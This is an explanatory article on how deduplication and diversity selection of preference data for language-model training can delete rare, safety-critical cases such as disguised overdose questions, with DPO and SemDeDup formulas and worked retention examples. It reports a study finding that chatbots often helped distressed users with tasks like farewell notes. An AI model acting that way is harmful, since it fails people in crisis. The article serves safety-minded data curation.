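# How diversity filtering of preference data affects rare, safety-critical cases

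## Preference data, diversity filters and rare dangerous cases

Preference data are records of which of two answers to a prompt a person, or sometimes another AI model, judged better. Developers of large language models use them late in training, once a model can write fluently and follow instructions, to shape how it answers. Raw collections contain many prompts that nearly repeat one another, so developers often delete near-copies, sort the rest into groups of similar examples and pick a varied subset. Diversity filtering is a common name for these steps.

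Filtering preference data for diversity should favour unusual situations, because it keeps fewer examples of common requests. But some situations are rare in the data, dangerous to get wrong and look like ordinary ones, and filtering might leave too few examples of them for a model to learn from. No published experiment appears to have filtered preference data for diversity and then measured rare, high-severity categories separately, so the evidence has to come from related problems.

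Suppose a user asks a chatbot how much of a common painkiller an adult can take in a day. Most people who ask this have a headache, but this user is planning an overdose and wrote ten messages earlier about giving away their belongings. The last message is the same in both cases, but someone with a headache needs the dose on the packet, while this user needs a reply that returns to the earlier remark, asks about it and points to a crisis line. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes this pattern, in which earlier signs of distress change the meaning of an ordinary request, and calls such cases "uncommon, but critically important to get right".

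Models still miss some rare dangerous cases. The nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), it found that leading models now encourage suicide far less often than earlier ones, but that most were too willing to help with tasks such as farewell notes even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Anthropic reported similarly uneven results for Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, which it released in late 2025. Both responded appropriately to more than 98% of single messages that carried a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in longer test conversations Opus did so only 86% of the time and Sonnet 78%. The two tests differ in more than length, so the gap is only a rough sign of how much harder context makes the task.

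### How models learn from preference pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "winning" and "losing"). In the overdose case, $x$ would be the whole conversation, $y_w$ the reply that responds to the earlier remark and $y_l$ the reply that gives only the dose. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to train on such pairs.

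The older way starts with a reward model, a separate model that gives each answer a score $r(x, y)$. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability that people prefer one answer to the other:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model until it gives high probability to the choices people made. Reinforcement learning then moves the language model towards answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

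Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It trains the language model on the pairs themselves, starting from a measure of how far training has changed the probability of an answer:

$$h_\theta(x, y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, whose adjustable parameters are $\theta$, gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The value of $h_\theta$ is positive for an answer that training has made more likely and negative for one that it has made less likely. DPO minimizes a loss that compares the two answers in each pair:

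$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}} \Big[ -\log \sigma\big( \beta \, [\, h_\theta(x, y_w) - h_\theta(x, y_l) \,] \big) \Big]$$

The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model near the frozen copy. $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over its pairs.

The expression inside $\sigma$ is a margin, which grows as training makes the chosen answer more likely, relative to the reference, than the rejected one. At a margin of 0 the loss for a pair is about 0.69, and it falls towards 0 as the margin grows. The pair's influence on the model also shrinks, because it is scaled by $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which is 0.5 at the start and about 0.02 once the margin reaches 4. The hundredth near-copy of a headache question therefore changes the model little if the earlier copies have already made the margin large, which is the best argument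 for removing it. The loss has no term for harm, so each pair enters the average with equal weight, whether a wrong answer would waste five minutes or kill someone.

Preference data affect how models handle crises. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude's replies on suicide and self-harm partly on human preference data and partly on data it generates from its own account of Claude's character. But people can prefer the worse response. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In feedback from Claude's users, conversations with moderate or severe potential for such distortion had thumbs-up rates above the baseline. A dangerous case can therefore pass every filter and still train the model toward the wrong response, and when there are only a few dozen pairs on a subject, a handful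 of bad labels has a large effect.

### Embeddings and clusters

To find near-copies, a filter needs a numerical measure of similarity. An embedding supplies one. It is a list of numbers that represents a text, produced by a model trained so that texts with similar meaning usually lie close together. A common measure of closeness between two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

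The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For the toy embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the value is 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

Whether the filter keeps a rare case depends largely on which text the developer embeds. If the developer embeds only the last message, the overdose question and the headache question are identical, and a filter that removes duplicates will delete one of them regardless of the answers attached. Embedding the whole conversation separates the two, but perhaps not by much, because one sentence about giving away belongings is a small part of a long exchange. Embedding the answers along with the prompt would help more, since a crisis reply and a dosage reply have little in common.

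Clustering sorts embeddings into groups. The widely used k-means algorithm starts with $k$ provisional centres, assigns each example to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. This procedure is meant to keep the total squared distance between examples and their centres small. Fifty crisis messages that lie near ten thousand medication questions add very little to that total. Splitting a large group therefore reduces the total more than giving the fifty their own centre, so they end up in the medication cluster.

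A filter can avoid this by embedding descriptions of conversations instead of raw prompts. Sharma and colleagues also used embeddings and k-means, but they first had a language model describe the behaviour in each conversation, then clustered the descriptions. A description can make explicit that a user is in acute crisis, even when the user's last message gives no hint of it.

### The usual order of filtering

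Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, break every selection method into two parts. A utility function gives each example a number, and a selection mechanism decides from that number whether the example stays. In methods that aim for diversity, the number depends on how similar an example is to the others in the dataset. Developers usually chain several methods together, roughly in this order:

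1. Collect prompts and answers, and have people or a model mark the better answer.
2. Remove duplicates. Semantic deduplication also removes examples with different wording whose embeddings are closer than a set threshold.
3. Cluster what is left.
4. Score each pair, for instance for quality or difficulty.
5. Select a subset of a fixed size that spreads over the clusters.
6. Train the model.

Each step works only on what the previous one kept, so if deduplication removes the last disguised overdose conversation, later balancing across clusters can't bring it back. Some losses may also happen before the first recorded step. Albalak and colleagues note that data-labelling companies commonly filter their data before delivery and document little about how.

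Developers accept the risk because filtering saves computation and can improve the model. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, built a preference dataset called UltraMix from five public ones. They kept pairs with well-written prompts, dropped the very easiest, kept only those in which a reward model also scored the chosen answer higher, cut the pairs with the lowest-scoring chosen answers, and only then removed duplicates. After they added some pairs back, UltraMix held 190,000, 30% fewer than TuluDPO, the best of the five sources. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters averaged 56.0 across 14 benchmarks after training on UltraMix, compared with 54.0 after training on TuluDPO. A Qwen model of similar size averaged 62.1, compared with 59.6.

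Those benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, common sense, instruction following, mathematics and code, but none tests how a model replies to a person in danger. Although Djuhera and colleagues labelled every pair for safety, they treated those labels as having low impact and built their filters on other signals. Their result is good evidence that a smaller dataset can produce a better model on average, but it doesn't show how the model handles rare dangerous cases.

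### Three meanings of "rare"

A case can be rare in real use, rare in the dataset, or isolated in embedding space. These are separate properties, and confusing them makes diversity filtering look safer or more dangerous than it is.

Rarity in use is the share of real conversations in which a situation comes up. The most specific figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). In an average week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. For possible psychosis or mania, the figures were 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million. If the 0.15% share still held, more than 1.3 million people a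 week would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

Sharma and colleagues measured a broader category, severe vulnerability, which covers acute crisis and imminent safety concerns of any kind. About one in 300 of the 1.5 million Claude conversations they studied, all from one week of December 2025, showed signs of it. They estimated that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 300,000 such conversations daily. Their figure can't be substituted for OpenAI's, because the definitions, products and units (conversations, messages, users) all differ. It also leaves out people who mean to harm others, such as someone making a disguised request for help with a weapon, because the first screening step excluded conversations with malicious intent.

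These figures are uncertain because the events are rare. OpenAI compares the difficulty to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If 50 of 100,000 messages show suicidal intent, a detector that is right 99% of the time, both on those messages and on the rest, finds about 50 real cases and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in 21 is correct. A developer who wants to protect crisis examples from a filter has the same problem finding them.

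A situation is rare in a dataset when few of the training examples show it, whether or not it is rare in real use. A random sample of 100,000 ChatGPT messages would contain about 50 with signs of suicidal thoughts, but a developer who pays specialists to write crisis conversations might have 5,000 in its training data. Requests that are common in real use can also be rare in the data. Djuhera and colleagues found that editing, role playing, brainstorming and planning each made up only 2–6% of the public datasets they compared, though many people ask chatbots for help with these tasks.

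An example is isolated in embedding space when it has no close neighbours. A message in an unusual dialect about an unusual poison would probably be isolated, and a diversity filter would tend to keep it. The disguised overdose question is rare in use and probably rare in the data, but it sits in one of the most crowded regions of the space, among thousands of ordinary questions about doses. Diversity filters measure crowding, so they treat it as redundant. The 5,000 specialist conversations might also be crowded together if the writers worked from a template, and a filter would then remove many of them. Isolated examples are not necessarily dangerous, since the most isolated one in the collection may be a garbled recipe or a page of random characters.

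### Severity and expected harm

Severity is how much harm follows if the model gives a wrong answer. The expected harm from a kind of situation is the frequency of wrong answers multiplied by that severity:

$$H_g = p_g \, e_g \, s_g$$

Here $p_g$ is the share of real use that belongs to group $g$, $e_g$ is the fraction of those cases the model gets wrong, and $s_g$ is the severity. In an invented example, formatting questions make up 10% of messages and have a severity of 1, while crisis messages make up 0.05% and have a severity of 10,000. If the model gets 1% of each wrong, the crisis messages account for 50 times as much expected harm as the formatting questions.

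Errors on such a group barely change average accuracy. If the error rate on crisis messages rose from 1% to 20%, the error rate over all messages would rise by less than 0.01 percentage points, but the expected harm from crises would grow twentyfold.

A typical diversity filter has no information about how often a situation occurs or how severe it is. It works with distances between the examples in a dataset. The density of those examples reflects how somebody collected them, which may have little to do with how often people meet the situation, and distance measures similarity of meaning, not consequences. Severity can be labeled, at least roughly. Sharma and colleagues had a language model grade vulnerability as none, mild, moderate or severe, and more than 95% of the grades on their validation set fell within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because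 a severe case graded as moderate counts as agreement. The grades also describe the user's condition, which is only part of what makes a wrong answer harmful.

### Count and share

A filter can reduce the number of examples in a group while increasing the group's share of the dataset. A group's retention rate, $\rho_g$, is the fraction of its examples that the filter keeps. If the retention rate for the whole dataset is $\rho$, the filter multiplies the group's count by $\rho_g$ and its share by $\rho_g / \rho$. For example, if 100 of 200,000 pairs are about crises, a filter that keeps 30% of all pairs and 60% of the crisis pairs leaves 60 crisis pairs among 60,000. Their share doubles from 0.05% to 0.1%, although 40 of them have been removed.

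A group's share of the pairs matters because it equals the group's weight in the DPO loss, which is an average over all pairs. If the developer trains for a fixed number of steps, share also determines how often the model trains on examples from the group. Count determines how many distinct situations the model can learn from, and repeating 60 conversations does not replace the missing 40. Djuhera and colleagues suspected that count matters more, at least in mathematics. Mathematics made up 17% of TuluDPO and 29% of a much smaller dataset called ORPO, yet models trained on TuluDPO did better on the MATH benchmark. The evidence is mixed, because models trained on ORPO did better on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, and the datasets also differ in quality.

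The first version of UltraMix shows that filtering can substantially change the share of each prompt category without being designed to. According to one table in the paper, information-seeking prompts fell from 48.6% of the pairs in TuluDPO to 28.5% in the filtered mixture, and reasoning prompts fell from 19.0% to 5.8%. Elsewhere the paper gives the starting share of information-seeking prompts as 38%, which would make that fall about half as large. Djuhera and colleagues noticed the problem because scores on instruction following and code dropped below TuluDPO's. They traced the loss to particular categories and added 20,000 pairs to repair it. A shortage of crisis conversations would not have lowered any of the scores they tracked.

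Even a count for each category can mislead. If 10 of the 100 crisis pairs in the earlier example were disguised and 90 were explicit, the filter could keep 60 explicit pairs and delete every disguised one. The category's retention rate would still be 60%, twice the rate for the whole dataset.

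## Removing near-duplicates

Whether a disguised crisis conversation survives deduplication depends on which examples the filter treats as copies and which copy it keeps. The mildest filters delete only literal repeats. *SP^2DPO* (2026), which presents a method for training on preference pairs, removed 11 of 61,135 pairs in preprocessing because they repeated a prompt identifier. A filter like that can hardly harm a rare category. Semantic deduplication can remove far more, because it also deletes examples that are worded differently but similar in meaning. Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023) built the best-known method, *SemDeDup*, for image collections from the web and then tried it on text.

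### SemDeDup step by step

1. Embed every example with an existing model. For images, Abbas and colleagues used CLIP, a model that places pictures and captions in the same embedding space. For text they used OPT, a small language model.
2. Sort the embeddings into $k$ clusters with k-means. They used 50,000 clusters for 440 million images and 11,000 for text.
3. Within each cluster, calculate the cosine similarity of every pair. Two examples count as duplicates if their similarity is above $1 - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number the developer chooses.
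4. Keep one example from each duplicate group and delete the rest.

Clustering saves computation. Comparing all 440 million images would take about $10^{17}$ calculations, while comparing them only within clusters takes a few trillion. The filter misses copies that land in different clusters, but Abbas and colleagues estimated that with 50,000 clusters it still found 89–95% of all copies. Preference datasets are so much smaller that a developer could skip the clustering. A dataset the size of UltraMix, with 190,000 pairs, needs only about 18 billion comparisons. Skipping the clustering would catch more copies, but it would also remove an accidental protection, because clustering keeps the filter from comparing a crisis conversation with the headache questions when they are in different clusters.

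The choice of $\varepsilon$ matters more. Abbas and colleagues adjusted it until the dataset shrank to the size they wanted, rather than judging when two examples mean the same thing. On the images, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.00095 removed about 20% of the data. Removing half took an $\varepsilon$ of 0.124, so any two images with a similarity above 0.876 counted as copies. At strict settings, the filter mostly finds the same picture with a different crop or colour filter, but at looser settings it also deletes different pictures of similar things. A developer who decides in advance to halve a preference dataset could likewise set a threshold that treats two separate conversations about medication as duplicates.

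SemDeDup also compared images without their captions. The equivalent for preference data is to embed the prompt without the answers, which is when a headache question and a disguised overdose question look most alike.

Many of the duplicates in the text collection came from templates. One cluster was full of placeholder web pages that were identical except for a person's name, and deleting all but one loses almost nothing. Two conversations with a chatbot, though, may differ only in a few words about giving away belongings, which can be a warning sign of suicide.

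### Which copy survives

In the original paper, SemDeDup keeps the example farthest from the cluster centre, meaning the one with the lowest cosine similarity to it. Secondary accounts disagree about whether it keeps the farthest or the nearest. Abbas and colleagues also tested keeping a random example and keeping the nearest, training image models on 40% of the data each time. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, was 66.90% with the farthest example, 66.90% with a random one and 66.73% with the nearest.

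The choice of which near-duplicate to keep hardly affects average accuracy, but it could decide whether a rare case stays in the dataset. A dosage question with one extra sentence about giving away belongings probably lies a little farther from the centre of a medication cluster than a plain dosage question. SemDeDup's default would then favour keeping the dangerous case, while the nearest-to-centre rule would favour the plain question. This is a guess about where the questions lie in the embedding space, and ImageNet accuracy can't test it.

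The published code can also delete a disguised case without keeping anything similar to it. It sorts each cluster and drops any example that is too similar to an earlier one, even one it has already dropped. For example, a cluster might contain four conversations in this order: A is a plain question about doses, B mentions a bad week, C adds sleepless nights, and D adds that the user has given away a guitar. If only neighboring conversations are too similar, the code keeps A but drops B for matching A, C for matching B, and D for matching C, so nothing close to D remains. A filter that compared each conversation only with those it had kept would keep A and C, and every deleted conversation would still have a close match in the data. *SieveIVF* (2026), which describes a data pipeline for Tencent's Hunyuan models, joins similar pairs into connected groups, so it would put all four conversations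 in one duplicate group regardless of their order.

When Meta prepared post-training dialogues for Llama 3 in 2024, it used a score to choose which near-duplicates to keep. It clustered complete dialogues with RoBERTa, an older language model, and sorted each cluster by quality score multiplied by difficulty score. Going down the list, it kept a dialogue only if its similarity to the ones already seen was below a threshold. Because the embedding covers the complete dialogue, a sign of distress in an earlier turn has at least some influence on it. But the choice is no longer random, so if a crisis dialogue and a polished headache dialogue count as near-duplicates, the method always removes the one with the lower score.

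More recent pipelines use other rules to choose which duplicate to keep. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes a variant of SemDeDup that keeps the video with the highest resolution and removed about 30% of the training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge collections of text. The filter looks for overlapping wording and keeps the document with the higher rank, which depends partly on the source. The developers accept some false matches to make it faster. Ranking by source could help preserve rare cases in preference data. If a developer ranked specialist crisis conversations above general chat logs, the filter would keep the crisis conversation whenever it matched a chat log.

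Developers also disagree about where to put the threshold. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a fixed cut-off, such as a cosine similarity of 0.95, as the usual practice and finds that it removes too much near the boundary. *CuraWeb* instead uses a weighted vote for pairs that score between 0.90 and 1.00, which preserves more technical documents. *Fine-T2I* (2026), a dataset for training image generators, treats prompts with a similarity above 0.8 as duplicates. It uses embeddings because filters based on shared phrases can delete prompts that share a template but differ in meaning. These thresholds aren't comparable, since two texts that score 0.9 with one embedding model may score 0.7 with another.

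Most of these recipes are for pretraining or for images, but CuratorKIT, an open-source library by Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), handles preference pairs directly. To find exact copies of a pair, it compares the prompt and both answers. It can then search for near-copies by overlapping strings of characters, with a default threshold of 0.85, and by embeddings, with a threshold of 0.92 in the published example. Including the answers helps separate the overdose case from the headache questions.

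CuratorKIT saves every rejected example to a file with the reason for the rejection, so a developer who had labelled the crisis pairs could calculate their retention rate. Its embedding filter also compares new examples with those it accepted in earlier runs, which keeps out repeats but could also block examples written to fix a weakness in the model. For example, if a developer writes 200 new conversations because a model handles disguised overdose questions badly, the filter can reject one of them for being too similar to an old headache question.

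### How a category's share changes

The effect on a rare category is easiest to calculate if the filter keeps one member of each duplicate group at random. An example in a group of $m$ then survives with probability $1/m$. If category $g$ has $N_g$ examples and example $i$ belongs to a group of size $m_i$, the category's expected retention rate is the average of those probabilities:

$$\rho_g = \frac{1}{N_g} \sum_{i \in g} \frac{1}{m_i}$$

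The same average over all $N$ examples gives the overall retention rate $\rho$. The $m$ members of a group each add $1/m$ to the sum, so each group adds 1, and $\rho$ is the number of groups divided by $N$.

A filter multiplies a category's share by $\rho_g / \rho$, so the category gains share if its average $1/m$ is above the dataset's average and loses share if it is below. Being rare has no direct effect, since neither $N_g$ nor the category's original share appears in the ratio.

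The formula also fits SemDeDup's code when the order within each cluster is random. An example with $d$ neighbours above the threshold survives only if it comes before all of them, which has probability $1/(d+1)$, so $d+1$ replaces $m$.

Two made-up datasets each have 100,000 pairs, of which 200 (0.20%) are safety-critical, and the filter keeps half of the pairs in each. The datasets differ only in how many near-copies the critical pairs have. In the first, 150 of the critical pairs form ten groups of 15 near-copies, and these groups contain no other pairs. In the second, 150 of the critical pairs have no near-copies.

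| Position of the critical pairs | Chance of survival | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a group of 15 | 1/15 | 150 pairs, 10 survive | 20 pairs, about 1.3 survive |
| In a group of four with three ordinary pairs | 1/4 | 30 pairs, 7.5 survive | 30 pairs, 7.5 survive |
| Isolated | 1 | 20 pairs, 20 survive | 150 pairs, 150 survive |
| Total | | 200 pairs, 37.5 survive | 200 pairs, about 159 survive |
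| Share after filtering | | 0.075% | about 0.32% |

The share of critical pairs falls by more than 60% in the first dataset and rises by almost 60% in the second. A developer who looked only at dataset size and the overall retention rate could not tell the two apart. Even in the second dataset, the model has 41 fewer critical pairs to learn from.

Supporters of deduplication are thinking of data like the second dataset. In the web text behind *CuraWeb*, some clusters held hundreds of thousands of documents, up to 99.96% of them duplicates. Removing those duplicates leaves more room for rare technical knowledge. Crisis conversations written by a language model, or by a few people sharing a template, would look more like the first dataset.

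Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, measured how close each document is to its nearest neighbour as a collection of web or synthetic text grows. For both kinds of text, the distance shrank at a predictable rate up to a certain collection size, and much faster beyond it. That size was about ten times smaller for synthetic text than for web text. If a developer generates thousands of crisis conversations with a model, many may therefore count as near-duplicates, and a fixed similarity threshold will probably remove a growing fraction as the number increases.

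### Collapse and absorption

The first dataset loses critical pairs in two ways. In one, which can be called collapse, filtering reduces variants of the same emergency to a single example. Fifteen users might say they have swallowed too many pills but differ in their age, which drug they took, how long ago they took it and whether anyone is with them. After filtering, the model has only one of those conversations to learn from.

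Collapsing a group of near-duplicates into one pair also makes labelling errors more dangerous. If people mark the wrong answer as better in 10% of pairs, a group of 15 almost certainly still has a majority of correct labels. If the filter keeps only one pair, there is a 10% chance that everything the model learns from that group is wrong.

The other way is absorption, in which the filter discards a dangerous prompt as a copy of a harmless one. In the first dataset, absorption removes only 22.5 pairs on average, compared with 140 for collapse, but it can remove every example of an emergency, while collapse always leaves one. If a dataset has five disguised overdose conversations, each in a group with three headache questions, the chance that none survives is $(3/4)^5$, or about 24%. The headache pairs kept in their place then train the model to give the dose.

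In one group out of four, the filter instead keeps the crisis conversation and removes the three headache questions, which might push a model towards over-refusal, that is, refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Two nearly identical prompts with different correct answers show a model which detail should change its reply, and the model can't learn this from the pair if the filter removes either prompt.

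### When repeated examples are redundant

A near-copy is redundant if training on it would change the model in almost the same way as training on the original. Kazdan and colleagues tested this with gradients, which give the direction in which an example pushes a model's parameters. They took 1,000 web texts, altered or translated each one, and compared the gradients of the two versions. In weaker models, some altered versions had gradients no closer to the original's than those of unrelated texts. In more capable models, the two versions had consistently similar gradients. A paraphrase may therefore add very little to a more capable model's training, even if it would add something new to a weaker model's.

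They turned this into a formula for the effective number of examples. With $n$ examples spread evenly over $K$ different meanings, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + a\,(n-1)/K}$$

where $a$ measures how closely the gradients of two versions of the same meaning agree, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Fifteen variants of a single emergency have $K = 1$. If $a$ is 0.1, they are worth about 6 independent examples. If $a$ is 0.5 they are worth about 2, and if $a$ is 1 they are worth only one. Collapse would then cost a strong model less than the raw count suggests.

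That argument works for true paraphrases, which the experiment used. But a conversation with a frightened 14-year-old is not a paraphrase of one with an adult nurse, even if both have taken the same drug. The argument is even weaker for absorption. The experiment measured how a model learns to predict the next word of a document, but the gradient from a preference pair also depends on its two answers. An overdose pair and a headache pair can have nearly identical prompts and still push the model towards different replies.

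*SEA-Guard* (2026) uses labels to identify redundant examples in training data for a Southeast Asian safety classifier. Each example is labelled safe or unsafe, and the filter removes those whose label is easy to predict from individual words. An unsafe message full of violent words is likely to be removed, while a disguised request in innocent language should stay. The method needs labels, and the examples are not preference pairs, but it shows that a filter can remove repetition without treating every similar-looking example as redundant.

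Whether repeats help also depends on the stage of training. In pretraining, heavy repetition harms the model. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), each additional pass over the same data does more harm than the last, especially with large models and little unique data. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues) found the worst results at an intermediate number of repeats.

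Even so, putting some repeats back can improve a pretraining dataset. *FineWeb2* (2025), a dataset of web text in more than a thousand languages, kept one document from each duplicate group but recorded the group's size. Judged by how often they passed the quality filters, documents with no copies or a great many tended to be worse than those in between. Repeating documents from the best group sizes up to ten times generally produced better models. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* also reports better pretraining datasets when developers set the number of repeats for individual documents. The size of a duplicate group is thus useful information, which is lost when a filter keeps one example without recording it.

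Repetition looks more helpful in fine-tuning, the later stage when developers train a model on example answers. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on worked solutions to reasoning problems. Models trained with 128 passes over 400 examples scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher on mathematics and science tests than models trained with one pass over 51,200. Part of the gain came from learning to finish answers, as models completed only 24% of them after one pass, compared with about 89% after 32. By analogy, a model might learn the general form of a good crisis reply from a few dozen examples if it sees them often enough, but it would still have no practice in recognising the disguised cases that the filter deleted.

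Removing more data does not always bring a benefit that could justify the risk. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), a paper on adapting a language model to manufacturing text, found no further gain from D4, a more aggressive method than SemDeDup.

### FairDeDup

The closest measurement of how semantic deduplication affects particular groups comes from images of people. In *FairDeDup*, Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP models on LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images of which 375 million were still available. They trained one model on all the available images, a second on the half left by SemDeDup, and a third on the half left by a corrected rule, also called FairDeDup. On six standard benchmarks, neither model trained on half the data scored more than 0.8 percentage points below the model trained on all of it.

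They then used the models to classify people in photographs by occupation or role, using 52 classes. For each class, they measured recall, the fraction of people in that class whom the model labelled correctly, and calculated the difference between two demographic groups. A gap of 0.3 means that recall was 30 percentage points higher for one group than for the other.

| Gap in recall | All data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
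|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, average class | .104 | .113 | .109 |
| Gender, worst class | .303 | .346 | .298 |
| Skin tone, average class | .100 | .112 | .105 |
| Skin tone, worst class | .354 | .342 | .320 |
| Middle-aged and younger, average class | .063 | .059 | .075 |
| Middle-aged and younger, worst class | .268 | .230 | .225 |
| Middle-aged and older, average class | .098 | .096 | .087 |
| Middle-aged and older, worst class | .252 | .248 | .153 |

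SemDeDup widened both the average and the worst-class gender gaps. For skin tone, it widened the average gap but narrowed the worst-class gap, and it slightly narrowed all four age gaps. In a separate image-search test, results for race and age were also mixed, while gender imbalance increased on every measure. The worst-class figures should be read cautiously because a class could qualify with only 25 people in each group. In a class that small, one changed prediction shifts recall by 0.04, about as much as the worst-class gender gap rose (from .303 to .346).

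To see what the filter removes, Slyman and colleagues also deduplicated a smaller set of photographs with demographic labels, repeating the process with ten random clusterings. SemDeDup reduced the share of people outside the largest group from 32.92% to 31.91% for gender, from 51.28% to 50.46% for skin tone, and from 44.74% to 43.62% for age. By the formula above, the retention rate for the smaller gender groups together was about 97% of the overall rate. These groups were slightly more crowded than average, but much less crowded than the critical pairs in the first made-up dataset.

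FairDeDup changes only the choice of survivor. The developer first lists the concepts to protect. Slyman and colleagues used 110 combinations of age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity. They wrote three short captions for each and averaged the embeddings to get a prototype $P_c$ for concept $c$. Within each cluster, the filter keeps a running average $\bar{s}_c$ of how similar the images it has kept so far are to each prototype. It picks an unvisited image at random, gathers the set $D$ of all images within the duplicate threshold, and applies this rule:

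$$c^* = \arg\min_c \bar{s}_c, \qquad x^* = \arg\max_{x \in D} \cos(x, P_{c^*})$$

The filter finds the concept that the kept images represent least and keeps the image in $D$ most similar to that concept. It then marks all of $D$ as visited. The first set in a cluster has no running average, so the filter keeps the image from that set with the highest average similarity to all the prototypes.

The rule recovered part of the lost share in each case, raising it to 32.29% for gender, 51.06% for skin tone and 44.06% for age. It also gave smaller gaps than SemDeDup in seven of the eight rows of the table. The exception was the average gap between middle-aged and younger people, which grew to .075. With harm categories in place of demographic concepts, the same rule might reduce absorption by favouring the crisis conversation over the headache question. It can't prevent collapse, because it still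 keeps only one example from each set. It also balances each cluster separately, so it can do little to balance two groups if k-means has already put them in different clusters.

We can infer little from these results about how large the effect would be for preference pairs. The groups outside the majority made up between a third and a half of the labelled photographs, whereas crisis conversations might make up 0.2% of a preference dataset or less. Web images also include many copies. Abbas and colleagues found that 30% of the images in their collection had a copy even at the strictest threshold. A curated preference dataset may have far fewer copies, in which case halving it would mean deleting many pairs that aren't copies, and the damage could be worse than in LAION. On the other hand, CLIP learned about people from scratch, while a language model has already learned a great deal about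 suicide and medicine before preference training, so it may handle some emergencies well even if no preference pair covers them.

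## Choosing a varied subset

A dataset without duplicates can still be larger than a developer wants to train on. The next filter picks a subset of a fixed size, and it can drop a critical case even if that case has no near-copies. Developers mostly pick the subset by equal sampling from clusters, k-centre selection or determinant-based selection. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) points out that researchers designed most selection methods for instruction data, in which each prompt has a single answer. These methods have no built-in way to compare a chosen answer with a rejected one.

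### Equal sampling from clusters

The simplest rule draws the same number of examples, $b$, from every cluster. Each example in a cluster of $n$ then has probability $b/n$ of being kept, much as each example in a group of $m$ duplicates has probability $1/m$. Clusters that are smaller than average therefore make up a larger share of the subset than of the original data, and larger clusters make up a smaller share.

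For example, a developer might sort 100,000 pairs into 200 clusters and draw ten from each, which leaves 2,000 pairs. If 50 explicit crisis conversations form their own cluster, they get ten places, and their share of the data rises from 0.05% to 0.5%. Another 100 conversations contain a disguised overdose question. They lie in a cluster of 5,000 medication questions and make up 2% of it. Each draw misses them with probability 0.98, so the chance that all ten miss is

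$$0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$$

A random choice of 2,000 pairs would include two of the disguised conversations on average and would miss them all about 13% of the time. Equal sampling works much better than random sampling when the embedding model can separate a danger from ordinary requests, and much worse when it can't. To have a 95% chance of including at least one disguised conversation, the developer would need to draw about 150 pairs from the medication cluster instead of ten.

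An isolated example usually joins the nearest cluster, where it has the same chance of being selected as any other member. Because k-means squares distances, a very distant example may get its own cluster, and then it is certain to be selected. Some versions of the rule select the centre of each cluster instead of a random member, which is worse for unusual cases. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tried this version on images and concluded that it fails to sample the tails of the data.

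### k-centre selection

Sener and Savarese proposed k-centre selection instead, as a way to decide which images people should label. It ignores how many examples a region contains and tries to leave none of them far from a chosen one. In symbols, it looks for the set $S$ of $b$ examples that solves

$$\min_{|S| = b} \; \max_i \; \min_{j \in S} \; d(x_i, x_j)$$

where $d$ is the distance between two embeddings. An exact solution takes too long on large datasets, so developers use a shortcut that starts with one example and repeatedly adds the one farthest from everything chosen so far. The largest remaining distance is then at most twice the best possible.

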